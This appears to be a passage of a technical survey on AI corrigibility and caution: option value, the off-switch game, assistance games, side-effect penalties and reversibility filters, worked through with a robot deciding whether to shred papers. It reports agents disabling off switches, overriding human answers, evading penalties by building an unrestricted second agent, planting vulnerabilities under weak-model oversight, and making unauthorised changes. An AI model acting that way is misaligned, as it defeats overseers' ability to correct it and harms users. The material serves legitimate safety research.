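The difference between the two is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. It is never negative, because picking the better alternative in each case does at least as well on average as picking one alternative for all cases. This holds even when benefits are measured in money, so it doesn't depend on risk aversion.

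At the desk with $p = 0.9$, the robot's second-period choice is whether to shred a boxed stack. Shredding adds 5 if the papers are junk and loses 44 if they matter. Without an answer from the owner, being able to shred later is worth only $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 44 = 0.1$. With her answer, the robot shreds only junk, which raises the value to $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the option value is 4.4. Fisher makes the general point that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime, and that the information has value only if the decision is still open when it arrives.

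The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that is left standing for now and will turn out to be either very valuable or ordinary. Preserving it brings a total of 320 if it is very valuable and 60 if it is ordinary, while clearing it later brings 140 in either case. With even odds, committing to preserve the forest forever is worth 190, while waiting to find out is worth 230.

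Option value makes irreversible actions harder to justify but doesn't rule them out. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible action may still be the right one. A robot that is 99% sure the papers are junk should shred them today, even though the owner will be back tomorrow. The effect can also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but it mattered less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth.

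Waiting can also close off options. The OECD points out that postponing action on climate change avoids spending that can't be recovered but allows irreversible warming. An agent would have to compare what it could still undo after waiting with what it could still undo after acting.

Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish information that arrives whatever the decision maker does from information that only acting can reveal. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast, and then the prospect of learning is a reason to act. How much action it justifies depends on how much is needed to get the information. If the robot could find out about the papers only by shredding some and watching the owner's reaction, it would have a reason to shred one sheet, but not the whole stack.

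### The value of free information

I. J. Good, a statistician, proved a general version of this result in 1967. Suppose an agent has a set of possible actions $f$ and will learn one of several mutually exclusive facts $E$ before choosing. Then

$$\sum_E P(E)\, \max_f\, \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f\, \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The left side is the expected utility of choosing after learning, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The inequality holds because the agent can always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done without it. The left side is strictly greater if the information might change the agent's mind.

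The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The information must also be free, and getting it must not change the agent's options or the utilities at stake. This last condition can fail when the information comes from a person. Sven Neth (2025) notes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a proposal from an AI assistant might change what its user wants, and that an assistant could have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

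### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to a robot that a person may want to stop. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it, which yields $U$, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

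If she is rational, she allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good outcomes of acting without the bad ones. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

$$\Delta = \min\left\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\right\}$$

The first term is the average gain the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the average loss it avoids by not acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best.

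For the robot at the desk, $U$ is the value of shredding minus the value of boxing, which is either 6 or −44. At $p = 0.9$, shredding without asking is worth 1 more than boxing on average, and asking first is worth 5.4 more than boxing. Asking is therefore 4.4 better than shredding without asking. This equals the option value above because in both cases the owner's answer prevents a 10% chance of losing 44.

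Neth retells an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and then the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Neth adds a case in which Rob is more confident and expects a value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob still asks, but the benefit of asking shrinks as Rob's confidence grows.

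The theorem depends on the person's choice reflecting what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about $U$ from being switched off, and waiting would be worth a weighted average of $U$ and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a robot that is certain of $U$ finds waiting optimal only if the person is rational. If it thinks she might make a mistake, it has a reason to stop her. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a version in which the robot first learns the person's preferences from noisy comparisons, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. They also find that the robot must be uncertain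 about her preferences for it to leave its off switch alone.

The theorem also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant can see which one it suits. The payoffs for running it are:

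| | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve when she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. Always asking does worse, even though the user is perfectly rational, because she can't tell which kind of code she would be approving. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can lead an optimal assistant to defer less often. If the assistant knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, always deferring remains optimal.

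They also note that the original result requires feedback to be available without any loss of reward. At the desk, a day's delay reduces the reward by 1, which is why the robot shreds today at $p = 0.99$. If the owner could answer at once, the robot would ask first at any $p$ below 1.

### Agents that have stopped learning

A two-phase agent may be as unsure about the reward as the robot at the desk, but it expects to learn nothing more about it, so an open option is worth no more to it than the average reward of using that option. It shreds the papers at 0.88, even if the owner is coming back tomorrow. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent has more to learn when a person holds its off switch, so it can no longer simply plan for the mean reward.

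An agent in an assistance game models the person, including what she may do or tell it later. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compare assistance with reward learning using a robot that has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the person wants. She is busy and can't answer questions yet. Every pie needs dough, so a robot that expects to hear from her later can make the dough now and leave the filling until she is free. A robot that has finished learning has no reason to wait, so it picks the filling with the highest average reward and bakes the pie. Garber and colleagues write that assistance combines learning the reward and acting on it in a single policy, which allows behaviour such as asking questions when the answers would be useful.

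The example of the owner who returns tomorrow is a simple case of a delayed specification assistance game, which *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) uses to analyse side-effect penalties. In this game, the agent can learn nothing about the reward before a certain time, after which it knows the true reward.

### Assistance games at scale

Solving an assistance game is hard because the agent has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Until recently, researchers had solved only small ones, with about ten possible rewards. *AssistanceZero* tackles a far larger game in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both players place and break blocks, and each change earns 1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 if it takes it further away.

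A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did so because it hadn't learned to guess the plan, though its inactivity could look like caution. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and a separate search procedure that uses those predictions to choose what the assistant does. With a simulated person, its assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

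The researchers also trained assistants much as language models are trained, first to predict what people do and then to imitate an expert helper. These assistants built about 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero in the same test. In a study with real players, people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. After it built walls one block too tall, the player broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant removed the rest.

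These results show that an agent can act usefully while unsure of its goal, even with an enormous number of possible goals. They provide little evidence about caution, because almost nothing in the game is irreversible. Misplacing a block lowers the reward by 1, and removing it restores the 1. An assistant that is 60% sure of a block therefore increases its reward on average by placing it, and can remove it later if it was wrong. A house in which some blocks exploded would better test whether the assistant keeps its options open.

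The search mattered only during training, since the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched it off and let the trained network choose actions directly. The network had therefore learned to infer the goal from what the person did, at least in this game. This bears on Shah's doubt that deep learning would produce a program that reasons like an assistant, although here the designers built goal prediction into the network. The researchers suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user whose task the assistant doesn't know and another judging whether the assistant completed it. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, but they did not test it.

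An assistant may also learn too little from what the person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps someone build one of two four-block shapes, one of them an L. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were working alone. Suppose she wants the other shape, and the robot initially gives that shape a 30% probability. Her most informative move is also a sensible first step towards an L, so even if the robot assumes she is perfectly rational, that probability rises only to 46%. The robot then completes the L whatever she does, even though it is uncertain what she wants and is watching her.

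To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted an L would have made the move that clearly signalled one, so the robot now takes the ambiguous move as evidence for the other shape. They prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step in a class of games where each goal leads to a distinguishable action. Other researchers have questioned whether it is safe to rely on people to signal this way, since a robot may misread someone who isn't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even so, their robot responds more to what she does, which gives her more control over the outcome.

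In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the assistant sees the reward for the actions the two players took, but not what other actions would have earned. Much of its information therefore comes from its own actions, as with the exploratory oil wells. Here the prospect of learning is a reason to try things, which is safe only if the assistant's mistakes would be tolerable.

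### Signals that mislead

Neth argues that the off-switch theorem is fragile. His simplest objection is that Rob may not learn what Alice really wants. She might mishear the question, lie, or be wrong about her own preferences. Suppose her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, whichever way she feels about the hotel. When Rob expects a value between −10 and 90, asking and obeying is worth

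$$40.5 - 41\epsilon$$

and booking at once is worth 40. Rob therefore books without asking if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%. In Russell's original example, where Rob is much less sure, asking remains better until $\epsilon$ reaches about 31%.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem. Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if asking didn't lower its reward and it could then do as it liked. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, however, it would book the hotel whatever she answered. Obeying her differs from listening to her because it removes the option to overrule her. An agent that has learned all it expects to learn has no reason to obey, a problem known as fully updated deference.

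One reply to Neth, from a referee, is that an assistant should not obey a signal it has good reason to distrust. The car with the toddler shows that this is sometimes right. Neth answers that this makes Rob's behaviour depend on its prior. Designers make Rob uncertain because they struggle to write down the right reward, and they are likely to find the right prior just as hard. His example is an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough in the plan and slightly distrusts people's answers, it goes ahead without asking. Neth accepts that agents might defer most of the time, but argues that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. He shows that deference is not guaranteed, but does not estimate how often it would fail.

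### Agents that refuse to learn

Neth also questions whether an agent would always want the information. Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general. An agent that thinks it might update badly can sometimes do better by declining free information. Agents averse to situations where they can't assign precise probabilities may also decline it, as may risk-averse agents, which give extra weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead them.

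This makes it hard to combine the two kinds of caution. Suppose the robot that plans for the worst 5% of its posterior starts at $p = 0.9$. Asking the owner takes no time and loses no reward, but her answer has a 4% chance of being wrong. If she says the papers are junk, $p$ rises to 0.995, just above the robot's threshold of 0.994, so it would shred them. If she says they matter, it would box them.

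Asking would earn the robot 9.76 on average if the papers are junk and 2.24 if they matter, because a wrong answer would then lead it to destroy them. The papers matter in all of the worst 5% of the posterior, so asking scores 2.24. Boxing the papers without asking scores 4, so the robot prefers not to ask. A mean-reward planner would ask, because it would value asking at 9.0 and shredding at 5. The risk-averse robot would also ask if the owner never made mistakes, because asking would then be at least as good as boxing under both rewards.

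A referee suggested to Neth that developers could avoid building agents with such decision rules. He replies that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their agents to be too. In the desk example, the robot's refusal does little harm, because it still boxes the papers and loses only the chance to clear them away permanently.

The harm is greater if the robot measures its rewards relative to shredding, because its threshold then falls to 0.044. If the owner tells it that the papers matter, $p$ falls only to 0.27, which is still above the threshold, so the robot shreds them anyway.

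## Explicit side-effect penalties

A designer can also get the robot to box the papers without giving it any beliefs about the true reward. She keeps the reward she wrote and subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state to which the actual state is compared. The function $d$ measures how far the two differ, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The designer doesn't have to list everything the agent might damage.

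Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they prefer a penalty to a ban. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase with only a small delay, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but also rule out the omelette, however much the owner wanted it. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the time saved by walking into the vase is too small to outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

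They tested several penalties in gridworlds, using a score hidden from the agent that ran from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best. For each penalty they picked the $\lambda$ with the highest score, so their results show what a well-tuned penalty can do, but a designer who had such a score would hardly need the penalty.

### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. It works if only the agent changes the world. In one test, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized based on what they could still reach or achieve scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In an office, an agent with this baseline would have a reason to take the papers from the owner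 as she carried them to the shredder.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

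Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency*. It compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks only some steps later, so the agent has to simulate what would follow from its action and from doing nothing, and compare the two futures.

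The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for good offsetting as well as bad. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Lindner et al. conclude that no existing baseline allows this kind of offsetting while preventing the kind in the conveyor-belt test.

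Doing nothing can be dangerous. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues note that a driving agent with a stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash.

### The measure of change

One way to measure change is to ask how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

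$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

With $\gamma_r = 1$, this is the probability of ever getting there under the best policy. A penalty of $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$ then equals 1 for every change the agent cannot reverse, large or small. In a third test, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route permanently traps the box in a corner, while a longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. The agent cannot restore the exact starting position after either route, so both receive a penalty of 1, and the agent takes the short one.

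Relative reachability considers every state instead of only the baseline. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\right)$$

A box in a corner makes more states unreachable than a box against a wall, so the agent takes the longer route. The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. Suppose a room holds a hundred vases, each intact or broken. Breaking one makes half the states unreachable, and breaking all hundred makes nearly all of them unreachable. The penalty for breaking all the vases is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

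Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies auxiliary rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the best return it could still get under $r_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, it then maximises

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

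An action that changes how well the agent could pursue many unrelated goals will probably also change how well it could pursue the true reward, even if the true reward is not one of those goals.

This penalty counts gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on lets it achieve more. Counting gains penalizes that, but it also discourages the agent from creating useful possibilities. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) recounts Stuart Armstrong's argument that the penalty also has a loophole. Because it covers only what the agent itself can achieve, the agent could build a second agent without the restriction and let that one gain power.

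Neither measure distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent would choose a reaction that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Raising $\lambda$ only makes it shut the plant down. The designer could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect which effects matter, but then she again has to specify what people value.

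### The weight

At the desk, the specified reward favours shredding by 6, so the robot shreds if the penalty is less than 6. Suppose the stack can be in three states (on the desk, in the box or shredded) and the robot uses relative reachability with $\gamma_r = 1$. Boxing incurs no penalty, because the robot can take the stack out again. Shredding puts two of the three states out of reach, so $d = 2/3$, and the robot shreds whenever $\lambda$ is below 9.

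The probability $p$ that the papers are junk does not affect the robot's decision. A robot with $\lambda = 8$ shreds the papers even if they almost certainly matter, and a robot with $\lambda = 10$ boxes them even if they are obviously junk. Neither robot changes its decision after watching the owner box an identical stack.

The threshold depends on how the designer describes the world. If the robot could use any of ten boxes and the designer listed each as a separate state, shredding would remove 11 of 12 states, and the threshold would fall to about 6.5. The number of stacks also matters. With two stacks there are nine combined states, and shredding both stacks removes eight. A robot with $\lambda = 10$ gains 12 by shredding both and incurs a penalty of only 8.9, so it shreds them, although it would have kept a single stack.

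Turner and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ loosely reflects how wrong the designer thinks her reward might be. In their gridworlds, no agent with $\lambda$ above 1 reaches its goal. Reaching it ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing under any auxiliary reward, so the penalty reduces a goal reward of 1 to $1 - \lambda$. The usual advice is to start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values may be very small, so one step down could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. This is most likely where small actions have large, unpredictable effects. For example, an agent that can predict how its movements will alter the weather is heavily penalized for moving at all.

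### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues compared versions of their penalty in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards and $\lambda = 0.67$. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
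|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

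The failures come from the choice of baseline and from whether the penalty counts gains. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the same choices as their method. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for their method in the crate world. But the agent that passed every test planned with a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned by trial and error disabled its off switch.

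SafeLife is a much harder test, with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and a separate score measures how much it disturbs green cells that its reward ignores. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single auxiliary reward, which a small neural network produced after 100,000 steps of random exploration. They compared the resulting agent with one that had no penalty and one that was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state.

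| Task | Reward, relative to no penalty | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Agent that pays for every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | higher | 28% | low side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward |

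The cruder penalty does better on side effects in two of the tasks. Nothing moves there unless the agent disturbs it, so the number of changed cells roughly measures the damage. Where cells appear at random, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, and it wanders without doing the task.

Turner and colleagues varied the final value of $\lambda$ on the first task. Without the penalty, the agent earned a reward of 31.4 with a side-effect score of 4.3. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it earned 30.9 with a score of 2.2, at 0.5 it earned 12.1 with a score of 1.0, and at 1 it earned 3.2 with a score of 0.3. At 5 it stopped moving. Side effects per unit of reward rose as $\lambda$ went from 0.1 to 1, so heavier penalties seem to have made the agent do less rather than act more carefully. Using eight auxiliary rewards instead of one also cut the reward to almost nothing, which surprised the researchers.

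### Adjusting the weight during use

Language-model agents that handle email and files also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 office tasks, each with an explicit list of the changes the user has authorised. Eleven models, including the now superseded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. More than half of the violations came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of them.

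Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to such agents and remove the need to fix $\lambda$ in advance. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U$. One of them is a harmless fallback $a_0$, such as doing nothing. A panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models, also scores each action, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

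$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The system then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of violations the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful action.

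This rule comes with a guarantee. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the weight above which the agent always takes the fallback. Since the fallback causes no loss, $\lambda$ can never climb more than one adjustment above $\bar\lambda$. Every loss above the target pushes $\lambda$ up, so the total excess has a limit, and after $t+1$ actions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

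The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses, but it can be loose at first. With $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a target of 5%, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 6% after 1,000.

In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, with a different amount of time for each patch. In half of the cases, the researchers secretly told it to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was always clean and served as the fallback. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

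| Tolerated rate | Chosen patches with a vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rate follows the target closely, but at strict targets the agent solves only a few more issues than the fallback. One likely reason is that the penalty uses absolute differences, so it rises whether an overseer thinks a thorough patch is better or worse than the fallback. The penalty reduced performance less in a text adventure game where the agent could lie, steal or hurt people. Without a penalty, 21.5% of the agent's actions were avoidable violations and it earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, 12.7% were avoidable violations and the reward was 55.5.

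The method requires information about which actions did harm, which the researchers had in the software experiment because they had planted the vulnerabilities. The method also controls the long-run rate of harm rather than each action, so a robot with a 5% target that clears a hundred desks may destroy important papers on about five of them. Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions.

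### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Such checks can test only whether someone can reverse a change, regardless of its size. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for a way to undo each tool call before an agent makes it. A person first writes a catalogue of which actions reverse which, with scores between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, cancelling for a fee scores less, and an action with no remedy scores 0. The filter blocks any call whose weakest step scores below 0.80.

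Kang and colleagues tested the filter with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Task reward improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, reward rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four weaker models, but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for the strongest. The strongest model's reward also fell for the shop, from 0.38 to 0.17. This may be the omelette problem again, since customers often ask for actions that nobody can reverse. The reward measures finished tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the filter prevented.

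Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes and have a person approve anything from R2 upwards. They treat an unknown tool as R4. They also labelled 536 real tools:

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A known further step makes up for it at a limited cost | 18 |
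| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse it, for example because outsiders have seen the information | 115 |

In the desk example, shredding would be labeled R4 and boxing R1, so the robot would ask the owner before shredding at any value of $p$. The labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 matched the original, and 67 were rated higher.

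They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their rules would have paused the agent. They could trace 29 attacks to a specific action. The rules caught all 29, while a simple rule of asking before every write caught 18. All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks, not from the five classes. In the harmless runs, the full system would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, so sorting the calls into classes did not reduce interruptions.

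In their experiments with undoing, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased whatever a colleague had written since. Dropping a database table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. Whether a closed browser tab came back with its unsaved text depended on the browser and the type of editor. How reversible an action is therefore depends on what happens after it, so a label on the tool cannot capture it. *Revisable by Design* (2026), by contrast, gives each task a reversibility ratio that the task's tools determine before the agent starts.

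Developers can also train the model to be careful with such tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated office tasks in which it had to get the user's confirmation before any destructive call, such as deleting an event or sending an email. Before training, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. Afterwards it made none on tasks of the same kind. When given an online shop's tools, which it had never seen, the model asked for confirmation much less reliably, because it had learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names. Adding each tool's effect to its description helped only a little.

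## Reading preferences from the state of the world

A side-effect penalty applies to a change whether or not the owner would mind it. To tell which changes she would mind, the robot needs evidence about what she cares about, and the state of the room when it arrives provides some. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that by the time people bring a robot into a place, they have usually lived there for a while and arranged it to suit themselves.

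"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" uses a main example in which Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest route runs through a vase. Alice has been walking around this room for a while. If she wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The vase is intact, so she probably wants it that way. The room also has carpets, but walking on them leaves no mark, so the robot learns little about whether she minds people doing it.

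An agent can infer what people want from the effort they have put into their surroundings. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) describes a visitor who walks into a room with an elaborate house of cards and takes care not to knock it down. Even a visitor who has never seen one before can tell that somebody worked hard on it. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) contrasts an intact vase with a dusty one. Dust settles regardless of what Alice wants, so it is no evidence that she likes dust.

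### The stack under the paperweight

Suppose the robot at the desk finds the papers neatly stacked under a paperweight. An owner whose papers mattered would leave them like that 60% of the time, and an owner whose papers were junk would do so 20% of the time. The arrangement is therefore three times likelier if the papers matter. The robot starts at $p = 0.9$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 0.75$$

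Shredding is now worth $50 \times 0.75 - 40 = -2.5$ on average and boxing is still worth 4, so a mean-reward planner boxes the papers. It still thinks they are probably junk, but the evidence has lowered the average reward for shredding. The planner isn't averse to risk and doesn't expect to learn anything more. Much weaker evidence would have had the same effect, since an arrangement only 1.23 times as likely if the papers matter as if they are junk takes $p$ from 0.9 to the threshold of 0.88.

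Evidence from the room can also make the robot bolder. A robot that starts at $p = 0.8$ boxes the papers. If it finds them in the wastepaper basket, and junk is nine times as likely as other papers to end up there, $p$ rises to 0.97 and the robot shreds them.

The same kind of evidence could have kept Alice's other robot out of the lava without worst-case planning. Suppose it finds a single trail of footprints on the map with the two routes, and the trail follows the longer one. Like the imagined demonstration of that route in inverse reward design, the trail raises the probability that the lava weight is −10 to 98%. The average lava weight falls to about −9.8, so a mean-reward planner takes the longer route.

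### Summing over possible pasts

The 60% and 20% in the desk example were assumed. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), calculates such numbers from a model of how Alice behaves. The robot starts work in state $s_0$ and assumes that Alice had already been acting for $H$ steps, beginning in state $s_{-H}$. It knows the transition rule and can measure the features, so the only unknown is her list of weights, $w$.

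The model of Alice is Boltzmann rationality applied to each action in turn:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s, w) = \exp\left(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\right)$$

$$Q_t(s,a) = w^{\top}\phi(s) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value to her of taking action $a$ now, including what she can still expect to collect before the robot arrives. $V_t(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. There is no separate $\beta$, because larger weights have the same effect as a larger $\beta$.

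The robot did not see what Alice did, so it adds up the probabilities of every history that could have ended in $s_0$:

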